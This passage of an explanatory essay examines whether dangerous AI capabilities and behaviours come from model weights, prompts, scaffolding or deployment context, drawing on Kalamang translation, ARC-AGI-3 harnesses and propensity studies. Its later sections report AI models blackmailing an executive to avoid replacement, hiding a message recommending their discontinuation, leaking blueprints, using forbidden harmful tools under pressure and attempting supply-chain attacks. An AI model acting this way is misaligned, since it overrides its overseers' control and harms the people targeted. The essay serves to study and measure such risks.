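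*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's example translations from its grammar explanations and tested each part on 100 sentences. The tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could read the whole book at once. The scores in the table measure overlap with a reference translation, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Added to the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
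|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammar explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example translations | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the examples. The explanations helped on their own, but added at most 0.7 points to the best result from the examples. Some of the gain from the explanations alone may have come from vocabulary, since replacing each English word with a Kalamang one from a word list scored 18.9. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the same sentences, and its translations into Kalamang scored within 0.2 points of those Gemini produced when given the whole book. The sentences contained the useful information, whether the model got it from the context or from training.

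This corrects the claim that the model had learned from grammatical descriptions, but it does not support the elicitation claim. Most of what the model could do in Kalamang came from the prompt, whichever part of the book supplied it. The weights contributed a good deal to the translations into English. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out that a model that knows English well can write a sensible English sentence once it has the meanings of the words. Translation into Kalamang is the better test of what the book added, and those scores stayed low.

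Later researchers have tried to improve this kind of learning or test it more strictly. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) gives models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for Kalamang, and asks them to reason through the grammar before translating. The word "elicits" in the title suggests that further training brings out the ability to learn from such material, though the knowledge of Kalamang could still come from the material itself.

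*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses invented languages. In one pair, the first language marks the past with "-qw" and the present with "-jx", while the second marks the future with "-qw" and the past with "-jx". A model can't have memorised these pairings in training, so it has to take them from the prompt.

*CL-bench* (2026) extends the idea beyond languages. Its 1,899 tasks, such as applying an unfamiliar system of rules or finding a pattern in experimental data, require knowledge absent from pretraining. The best model in the original test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. The best models are now well ahead of GPT-5.1, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. The result still shows that a model can learn some new tasks from its context, but often fails even when the context contains the necessary material.

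### Whether in-context learning makes hidden dangers unlikely

Some researchers see in-context learning as a reason to worry less about hidden dangerous abilities. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the debate to reports of "emergent" abilities, which larger models have but nobody could have predicted from smaller models that lack them. If dangerous abilities can emerge this way, a large model might have some that its developer doesn't know about. Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, infer that models have no latent hazardous abilities. Their reasoning is roughly that an ability isn't hidden in the weights if it appears only because the model adapts to its prompt.

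An ability that depends entirely on the prompt may still come from training. A locked model shows its skill only when given the right prompt, even though researchers know the skill is in the weights. To conclude that a prompt added an ability, researchers need evidence that its examples taught the ability and did not merely identify it. With GPT-3's French, the examples mostly identified an ability the model already had.

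O'Brien and colleagues tested for knowledge more directly. Their unfiltered model, which was pretrained on the biology texts, could answer questions about them with no examples or abstract in the prompt, while the filtered models could not. Because removing the texts removed the ability, training must have put it in the weights. The questions were only a stand-in for a hazardous skill, but the result shows that a model's weights can already contain at least some of the knowledge such a skill requires.

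Newer models make the reassuring conclusion harder to defend. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at cyberattacks, and OpenAI classes its cyber capabilities as "Critical" under its own safety standards. Berti and colleagues also report deception and manipulation in models trained to reason. These results don't show how much each behaviour depends on the prompt, so they can't refute the in-context learning explanation, but they do mean that a conclusion about 2023 models can't be assumed to hold for 2026 models.

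Even if the explanation were right, it would offer only limited reassurance. A model that can learn almost anything from its context could be dangerous without a hidden dangerous skill, because a user could supply the material. The danger would then depend on who has that material and how well the model can use it.

### The same weights with different scaffolding

Scaffolding can change results as much as any text. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore each one to work out its rules and goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It gives Astra a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness.

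Between moves, the standard harness keeps notes that the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the state of the model's reasoning, according to ASCII.jp. Neither harness's description mentions added information about the games, so the extra 37.2 points probably came from preserving what the model had already worked out.

An earlier OpenAI model gained from similar changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reran the test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off, and reported 38.3%.

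| Model | ARC Prize's setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The setups in each column may not be identical, so the table is only a rough comparison. Astra's 99.9% score required both its weights and the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, but a setup with similar features took the older model only to 38.3%.

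François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in a response added to The Decoder's article that a fair test should not allow a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. It can allow general settings available to every customer if the tester reports them and their cost. This distinction also helps with the elicitation claim. A harness that contained the rules of the games would supply part of the answer, while one that preserves the model's own reasoning is closer to letting Kevin take notes while he examines a vase.

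Even so, the notes in these games contain information that was never in the weights, because Astra could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game only by acting and observing what happened. Scaffolding can therefore bring in information from the surroundings that no one wrote into a prompt. Counting the scaffolding as part of the model would not change where that information came from.

### A prompt as a program

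The strongest theoretical case for the power of prompts comes from Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They designed a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any function a computer can compute, provided that it gets the right prompt. In symbols, there is a network Γ such that for every computable function φ there is a prompt π_φ with

readout(Γ(π_φ, x)) = φ(x) for every input x

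Here "readout" is a simple procedure that extracts the answer from the network's output. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input. For instance, one prompt for multiplication would work for all pairs of numbers.

The prompt is a program in a very simple language. The program works on two rows of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with a pointer to one cell in each row. An instruction can move a pointer, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what a cell holds, or halt. Five instructions, numbered from 0, are enough to reverse the value of one cell:

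0. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 3.
1. Write 1.
2. Halt.
3. Write 0.
4. Halt.

If the cell holds 0, the program continues to instruction 1, writes 1 and halts. If it holds 1, the program jumps to instruction 3, writes 0 and halts. The transformer runs such a program by writing down each step. It can look back through this record to recover what the cells hold and its position in the program.

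In Qiu and colleagues' network, the weights contain only the rules for running programs, and the prompt contains the program. The network can't have memorised every computable function, because there are infinitely many and the network is finite. The prompt can't be a list of answers, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs.

Nobody trained this network, however, and real models lack some of its features. Its arithmetic is exact, its attention can pick out the best-matching positions and ignore everything else, and it can write as long a record as it needs. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) drops the assumption of exact arithmetic. It proves that a network with a fixed number of bits can also compute anything computable when the prompt describes the program, as long as its context window can grow with the memory the computation needs.

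Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a more usual design in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no fixed transformer with limited precision can do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length. As the input grows, rounding makes the codes that mark each token's position start to repeat, and some attention weights become so small that they round to zero. But a system that runs the same kind of network in a loop with a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation. Scaffolding can therefore overcome a limit of the weights alone in theory, as it does in ARC-AGI-3.

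### The limits of practical prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that ordinary text prompts of practical length can't make a fixed model solve every task. They count a prompt's length as practical if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the answers. A task is a set of questions with required answers, and the model solves it if it gives those answers a high enough probability. For certain sets of questions, no transformer has a suitable prompt of practical length for every possible set of answers.

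Short prompts cannot elicit every possible answer, partly because there are too few of them. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the model always picks the most probable next token. There are 1,111 prompts of up to three tokens, counting the empty prompt, so the model can give at most 1,111 different answers to a given question. There are a million possible six-token answers, and at least 99.8% of them cannot be produced by any of these prompts.

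Longer prompts create a different problem, because the question becomes a smaller share of the context and attention spreads over all of it. Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives nearly the same output for any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". Keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's can avoid both problems, but only for some networks and tasks.

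These results are consistent with those of Qiu and colleagues, who found a prompt for every computable function, because the networks and the rules are different. Qiu and colleagues chose a network whose attention can pick out one position however long the context is, so a long program doesn't dilute its attention to the question. They also let the network write out its working and read the answer from the end, while Yu and colleagues require the answer straight after the question. Qiu and colleagues also put no limit on the length of the program. Yu and colleagues note the difference and point out that the earlier proof relies on a specially constructed transformer.

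Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a working prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof converts a standard logic puzzle into a network and a task, so that a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Any method that always found working prompts quickly could therefore be used to solve these puzzles quickly too.

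This result covers the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that a prompt for a particular real model is hard to find. A prompt could also still exist for every function. Someone who already has a program can translate it into Qiu and colleagues' language without any search, but if they know only what answers they want, they have to find a program that produces them.

### Asking where the information came from

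Qiu and colleagues' network runs prompts as a Python interpreter runs scripts. The claim that prompts bring out what a network already contains would be true of this one only in the trivial sense that it can run any program it is given. In that sense, it would also contain every cyberattack, including those nobody has thought of.

A more useful question is how much of the information that a task requires came from the prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the help of the weights, provides a way to ask it. The model's own predictions give an upper limit on that length. If a prompt is enough to produce the behaviour, the information it adds is at most about

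Σ −log₂ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt and p is the probability that the model gave each one. Standard methods of data compression can rebuild the prompt from that many bits and the model. Suppose the prompt is a manual of 1,000 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of one half, the manual adds at most about 1,000 bits. If it gives each a probability of 1 in 64, the limit rises to 6,000. A model that had learned the manual by heart would predict nearly every token, so pasting the manual in would add almost nothing.

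The limit can be far too high, because it also includes the wording and any irrelevant passages. Safety training may lower the probability of text the model has learned well, so researchers should use the version from before that training if they can. They can also shorten the prompt piece by piece to see when the score falls, and compare the result with that of a model trained without the relevant material, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

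The elicitation claim is hard to apply when a user pastes in complete instructions for something dangerous and asks for a tidy checklist. Nearly all the dangerous information came from the prompt. The model contributed general reading and writing skills, which it could have applied equally well to a recipe. Although the weights never changed, it would be misleading to say that the prompt brought out a dangerous capability from them. The user could also have followed the instructions without the model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which give a model dangerous information that a person could have looked up directly.

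If the prompt includes a document of instructions and the model corrects a wrong step, the correction came from the weights, unless the rest of the document implied it. The same is true if the model adapts the instructions to different equipment or explains a step that the user doesn't understand. Instructions that are complete for an expert often leave out what a beginner needs, so a long prompt can supply most of the information while the weights supply the small part that determines whether the user succeeds.

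A model may need skill to use the information in its context, so the amount of information supplied does not show how much credit the context deserves for a correct answer. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements for correct answers to the CL-bench tasks to the task or the supplied material. Another 0.4% could not be derived from the context, and the rest came from passages too short to judge. Yet the best model in the original test had failed more than three-quarters of the tasks. It could not reliably find, combine and apply the facts in the context.

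When a prompt contains pasted instructions, researchers therefore need to compare results as well as apply the information test. They can measure what the model does without the instructions, what a person does with the instructions alone, and what a person does with both the instructions and the model. The model adds little to the danger if the instructions alone are enough. But if people succeed with the instructions only when the model helps them, the model makes a real contribution, even though the prompt supplied nearly all the facts.

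## Whether dangerous behaviour comes from the model or from its situation

A model that can write a working cyberattack may never launch one unless someone asks it to. Whether it uses that skill on a particular occasion also depends on its propensity to act that way, so knowing whether the skill came from the weights or the context doesn't explain why the model used it.

### Changing the situation or changing the model

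Researchers can look for the cause of a behaviour by testing one model in different situations or different models in the same situation, though both comparisons need many runs. If a model deceives users more often in one situation than in another, the difference comes from the situation, because the weights were identical. If two models behave differently with the same prompt, tools and safeguards, the difference comes from the models.

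Neither comparison shows how much each cause contributes to a behaviour. The figures in this table are invented. They show how often two models sabotage a colleague's project, depending on whether the project would lead to the model being replaced.

| | Ordinary project | Project that would replace the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 5% |
| Model B | 2% | 60% |

Model A sabotages an ordinary project 1% of the time, and model B sabotages a threatening one 60% of the time, a difference of 59 percentage points. Adding the threat first raises the rate by 4 points, and then switching from model A to model B raises it by another 55. Switching models first raises the rate by 1 point, and then adding the threat raises it by another 58. The threat therefore accounts for either 4 or 58 of the 59 points, depending on which change comes first.

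The effect of the threat depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaging the two orders would attribute 31 points to the threat and 28 to the model, but the threat didn't raise either model's rate by 31 points. The table supports the more limited claims that model B is dangerous when threatened and that either removing the threat or using model A would prevent most of the sabotage.

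### Simulated tools and rising pressure

It is hard to test whether a model would misuse a skill that it may not have. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving models simulated tools for dangerous actions in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources without permission). In each of 979 scenarios, the model had a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool needed no inputs, so using it took no expertise. The model's instructions forbade using the harmful tool and described the damage it would do.

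Whenever the model called the safe tool, the software returned an error that cited a fault elsewhere in the system. The researchers then sent up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, from increasingly senior people. In one series, the deadline moved from over six months away to less than an hour. Other series concerned money, the model's replacement, offers of influence, scarce resources or weaker monitoring. The model could keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool, which ended the run.

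Without any pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in about 2.2% of scenarios, but Qwen3 8B, a small open model, did so in about 57.8%. By the highest pressure level, the models had used it in an average of 46.9% of scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%. When asked directly, the models called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99% of the time.

Some of the increase could come from repetition. The score counts any use of the harmful tool during a run, and a full run has thirteen stages, including the one without pressure. A model with a constant 5% chance of using the tool at each stage would use it in about 49% of full runs (1 − 0.95¹³), even if the pressure messages had no effect. Comparing these runs with equally long runs with neutral messages would isolate the effect of pressure. However, Sehwag and colleagues report that models often switched to the harmful tool as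 soon as the pressure began, which suggests that the messages had some effect.

Sehwag and colleagues also gave the harmful tools innocuous names, but kept the tools' functions and the warnings about them the same. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". OpenAI's o4-mini used the harmful tool in 15.8% of scenarios with the original names and 59.3% with the new ones. Repetition can't explain this increase, and the new names gave the model no extra reason to cause harm. The researchers conclude that the model's safety training had taught it to avoid alarming words more than harmful consequences.

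### Threats and conflicting goals

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic varied the apparent motives of 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and, in the main version, that he will replace it later that day. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but the researchers wrote the emails to suggest that nothing else would stop the replacement.

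The researchers varied whether the model faced a threat and whether it faced a goal conflict. Under a threat, the company was about to replace the model. Under a goal conflict, the model's instructions gave it a goal, usually to serve American interests, and the company was moving in a different direction. The table shows how often four of the models attempted blackmail. Each rate in the first two columns is based on 100 runs.

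| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

These real results show the same kind of interaction as the invented ones. Removing the goal conflict lowered GPT-4.1's rate by about 80 percentage points but Claude Opus 4's by only 10. A test with only the threat would have suggested that GPT-4.1 was safe in this situation. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with the main prompt, but did so 12% of the time after a small addition to it.

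The versions without a goal conflict also gave the model no goal, so the table can't show whether GPT-4.1 needed the conflict or only an instruction to pursue something. In another experiment, a supposed rival company asked the model for confidential blueprints. Claude Opus 4 leaked them with each of eight assigned goals, at rates ranging from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was individual autonomy. The eight goals were four pairs of opposites, so the model can't have been pursuing a single fixed aim. It took its aim from the prompt, and its weights determined how readily it would break rules to achieve it.

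### Twelve factors at once

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested goal instructions and goal conflicts separately, along with ten other factors. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran 23 models a total of 628,653 times across 11 simulated settings, setting each factor at random. They measured "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own in ways that people would disapprove of. In one setting, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a message that recommended discontinuing the model.

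Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system that misbehaves in order to achieve something. They included threats, human oversight and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, which means behaviour that goes against what people intend. The researchers estimated each factor's effect with the formula

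odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. The number b sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular setting, and each c is the effect of one factor. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to about 50%. The second increase is much larger in percentage points, so the factor can seem to interact with the starting rate even though it doubles the odds in both cases. In the invented table, the interaction is in the odds themselves, because the threat multiplies model A's odds by about 5 and model B's by about 74.

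Järviniemi and colleagues also estimated how much of the explained variation came from strategic factors. Suppose adding only the strategic factors improves the formula's fit to the data by 60 units, adding only the others improves it by 50, and adding all twelve improves it by 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 units if they are added first and 50 if they are added last, so their average share is 55%. For most models, the actual share was between 30% and 70%. The share depends on the same averaging as the invented table and on which factors the researchers chose. Because it depends on that choice, AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* calls the difference between the two groups "somewhat arbitrary".

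Goal instructions and goal conflicts each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. Where either had a large effect on a particular model in a particular setting, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to consult people also had large effects. Adding irrelevant text increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's, so the effect of even this apparently neutral change depended on the model.

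A change in measured behaviour may also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models were especially sensitive to goal conflict in a setting where a user asked them to send an urgent email about buying computer chips. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The scoring counted this as unsanctioned, but caution could explain it just as well as a hostile goal.

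### The same situation with different models

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software to reach the people who rely on it.

If the simulations were otherwise alike, the difference came from the models, but it could reflect skill as well as propensity. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the other in 20%, they complete attacks in 27% and 6% of runs despite being equally inclined to try. Separating the two explanations requires counting attempts as well as completed attacks. PropensityBench avoids the problem because its harmful tools take no skill to use.

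Astra is more prone to misbehave than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only in some situations. OpenAI says that, in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra's behaviour received 34 serious flags (about one per 1,600 tasks) and Sol's received 73. But Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

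These results don't contradict AISI's, because a model can be safer in most situations and more dangerous in a particular one. Which of two models is more dangerous can depend on the situation, and Anthropic's two scenarios show this even more clearly. When there was both a threat and a goal conflict, Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted blackmail in 65% of runs and Qwen3-235B in 9%. In the blueprint scenario, which had a goal conflict but no threat, Sonnet leaked the documents in 4% of runs and Qwen in 76%.

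Comparisons between companies' models can also be unfair, even when every model gets the same prompts. Anthropic had revised its prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, and did not search for scenarios in which other models would do worse. Its blackmail rates therefore can't be used to rank how prone the models are to misbehave in general.

### Narrow training and narrow examples

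Two released models differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely shows which part of development caused a difference in behaviour. Comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself makes the cause easier to identify. Using this method, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment without changing the model's weights. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites both findings.

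Wolf and colleagues' mixture theory may explain how fine-tuning and prompting could produce behaviour that looks the same in a test. Fine-tuning could raise the starting weight of a harmful component, while examples in a prompt could add evidence for that component.

Examples in a prompt affect only conversations that contain them, while fine-tuning affects everyone who uses the new model. The effects of fine-tuning may also depend on context. *Conditional misalignment*, another paper cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reports that common remedies can leave bad behaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. Such a model would resemble a password-locked model, except that the trigger would bring out bad behaviour instead of a skill.

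Examples in a prompt can lead a model to behave in ways the examples don't show. Suppose the examples contain only bad medical advice, and the model then recommends fraud. The model must have connected bad medical advice with other kinds of wrongdoing. That connection came from the weights, although the model might never have acted on it without the examples.

### The objection that scenarios prompt a role

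Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who also work at AISI, doubt that such experiments reveal much about what models tend to do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs they hoped to see.

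The blackmail scenario gives the model obvious cues: a character to play, a secret to exploit and no honest way to succeed. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model that blackmails Kyle can behave unethically, but say this is little evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. They compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose willingness to hurt rivals on stage doesn't predict what he will do offstage.

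They also argue that a frightening story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. Some experiments tell a model to complete a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down. If the model sometimes continues with the task, the contradictory instructions may be the only reason. A model might be just as inconsistent if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

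Anthropic's control runs address part of the objection. No model attempted blackmail without a threat or a goal conflict, so the motive in the scenario mattered, and the secret and the email account were not enough to prompt blackmail. But fictional blackmailers usually have motives too, so a model that was continuing a story would probably respond to a threat in much the same way as a model that wanted to avoid replacement. The control runs don't distinguish between these explanations.

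The models did not consistently obey instructions. When Anthropic added explicit orders not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking documents fell from 96% to 75%. However, a model can break an order because it gives another instruction priority or because the story seems to call for the harmful act.

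### Whether the model treated the scenario as real

In another version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. The model stated that it was in a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and in a real deployment in 21.4%. It attempted blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it called tests (about 21 runs) and 55.1% of those it called real (about 59). If it had misbehaved mainly because it recognised a fictional exercise, it should have attempted blackmail more often in the runs it called tests.

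Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour. The researchers also didn't randomly assign whether the model believed the scenario was real or a test, so something else in its reasoning could have led it both to call the scenario real and to choose blackmail. Playing a role could produce the same pattern, since a character in a story normally treats the events as real. But the result makes it risky to assume that a model will behave better in actual use than in a test it recognises.

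Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models often remarked, without being asked, that they might be in a test, and that goal conflict made such remarks more likely. A factor that seems to change a model's willingness to misbehave may therefore also change whether the model suspects a test. Removing the suspicion would require more realistic scenarios, in which the researchers could not easily include all twelve factors.

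### Scenarios tuned until a model misbehaves

Researchers usually find misbehaviour by revising a scenario until some appears, which can make a detail of the scenario seem to cause misbehaviour when it doesn't. Suppose they write 100 versions of a scenario involving a threat, and the model misbehaves 2% of the time in every version, with or without the threat. If they run each version 50 times, at least one will probably produce four or more cases by chance, a rate of 8% or higher. If they then remove the threat from that version and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%, and the threat will appear to have caused the misbehaviour.

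To limit what they call circular analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues revised their scenarios using randomly chosen models and combinations of factors, so that they didn't favour versions with a threat. This makes their estimates of each factor's effect more credible, but doesn't make the settings typical of real use. They acknowledge that scenarios built to produce misbehaviour may encourage models to role-play.

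Järviniemi and colleagues' method also allows a partial test of the role-play objection. A system that misbehaves to achieve a goal should do so less when misbehaving can't achieve it. Whether the action would work had little effect on the models, while the goal conflicts, which were more prominent, had more. The researchers take this as some evidence that prominent story details influence models more than expected consequences do. However, they were subtler about whether the action would work than about the conflicts, and they couldn't tell whether the models had understood that information.

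AISI's summary says the study's results support claims that earlier examples of misbehaviour were partly due to genuine misalignment in those situations. The paper is more cautious, as it avoids calling the behaviour misaligned and says the results provide no direct evidence about the deeper questions of how models make decisions. The experiments reliably show that certain situations make misbehaviour more likely, but they don't show why.

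A model that is playing a role can still have a disposition to behave that way. A glass that breaks only when struck has a disposition to break, and a model that plays a blackmailer whenever a story invites it has a disposition to do so in such stories. To predict the model's behaviour more widely, we need to know how many other situations produce the same behaviour. The comparison with an actor implies that few will. Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest a wider pattern, since goal conflicts usually increased misbehaviour across different models and settings. However, all of those settings were artificial, and some were variations on the same scenario.

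### Playing a role with real tools

If a model uses a real email account to send an executive a blackmail threat, the executive receives it whether the model was pursuing a goal or continuing a story. A model that plays an attacker is harmless only if its tools can't reach real targets. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity exercise, even though the task was artificial.

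The role-play explanation can still change an estimate of risk, because it bears on how often the behaviour will occur. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of dramatic situations like Kyle's and in 0.01% of ordinary ones, and that one task in 100,000 is dramatic. Ten million tasks would then include 100 dramatic situations, with about 60 incidents, while the ordinary tasks would produce about 1,000. If the incidents were equally serious, those in ordinary tasks would cause more harm in total, even though the 60% rate would attract more attention.

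These figures assume that dramatic situations arise by chance, but people who want a model to misbehave can create them. In Anthropic's blueprint scenario, the models had no specific evidence that the email from the rival company was genuine, yet every model leaked the documents in at least some runs. If attackers staged such situations often enough to make one task in 1,000 dramatic, ten million tasks would include 10,000 dramatic ones and lead to about 6,000 incidents. A model that readily takes on a harmful role would then be dangerous because anyone able to email it could prompt it to do so.

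The cause of the misbehaviour also affects which remedies are likely to work. If a model misbehaves because the context resembles a story about a threatened machine, a developer could remove the dramatic cues or train the model on similar stories in which the machine behaves well. If it misbehaves because it is pursuing a goal, removing the cues might leave the goal in place, and the misbehaviour could return in a very different situation. Limiting what the model's tools can do would reduce the harm in either case.

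## Risks from building a model and risks from how it is used

A developer can prevent harm by limiting a model's tools, without changing the weights or finding out why the model misbehaves, so something besides the weights must contribute to the risk. This is a problem for the last step of the argument, which is that if the capability came from development, the risk did too.

Most serious harms involve both risks from building a model and risks from how it is used. Risks from building a model depend on how its developer trained, tested and stored it, including the choice of training data and the security of the computers that hold the weights. Risks from use depend on who runs the finished model, what they want from it, and which tools and safeguards it has.

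### The conditions for a harm

Suppose that criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers. At least five conditions have to hold.

| Condition | In the hospital attack | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can write a working attack on the hospital's software | The developer, through training |
| Trigger | Criminals ask for the attack, or an AI agent starts one itself | Police, through deterrence; the developer, by making the model less inclined to attack |
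| Access | The criminals can use the model, and it has the tools it needs | Whoever controls the accounts, weights and tools |
| Missing safeguards | No refusal, filter or monitor stops the attack | The developer and any company that deploys the model |
| Vulnerable target | The hospital's software still has the flaw | The hospital and its software suppliers |

If we take each probability on the assumption that the conditions before it hold, the chance of harm is their product:

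P(harm) = P(trigger) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(target vulnerable) × P(model succeeds)

With invented figures of 50%, 40%, 10%, 50% and 90%, the chance of harm is 0.9%. If the developer publishes the weights, the criminals can certainly get the model and remove its safeguards, so the second and third figures become 100%. The chance of harm rises to 22.5%, which is 25 times as high, although the weights are the same.

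The last step of the argument is right that the capability is necessary, since the criminals could not do harm this way if the model could not write the attack. But they also couldn't do it if the hospital had fixed the flaw, and nobody would conclude that the whole risk came from the hospital. The 22.5% can't be divided into shares in a unique way because, as in the sabotage example, the effect of changing one condition depends on the others.

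In practice, the conditions also affect one another. A more capable model may attract more criminals, and it may find flaws that the hospital didn't know about. The criminals might also have succeeded without the model. If their chance was 0.5% with other tools, a model that raises it to 0.9% adds only 0.4 percentage points.

Some developers already define threats by how a model is used as well as by what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a threat from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This category covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Only the last condition is a capability, so a company could take the same model out of the category by relying on it less or withdrawing its access.

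### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into clicking a link or opening an attachment. In their own small tests, language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The malicious part is the document or web page, which the model is not given, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

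Unlike jailbreaking, this kind of misuse doesn't require the attacker to defeat the model's safety training, because the training should allow the request. Better safety training wouldn't help, since the model lacks the information needed to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. They say that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the weapon. Most questions someone would ask along the way concern ordinary biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. On disinformation, they cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the impact of false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries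 of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

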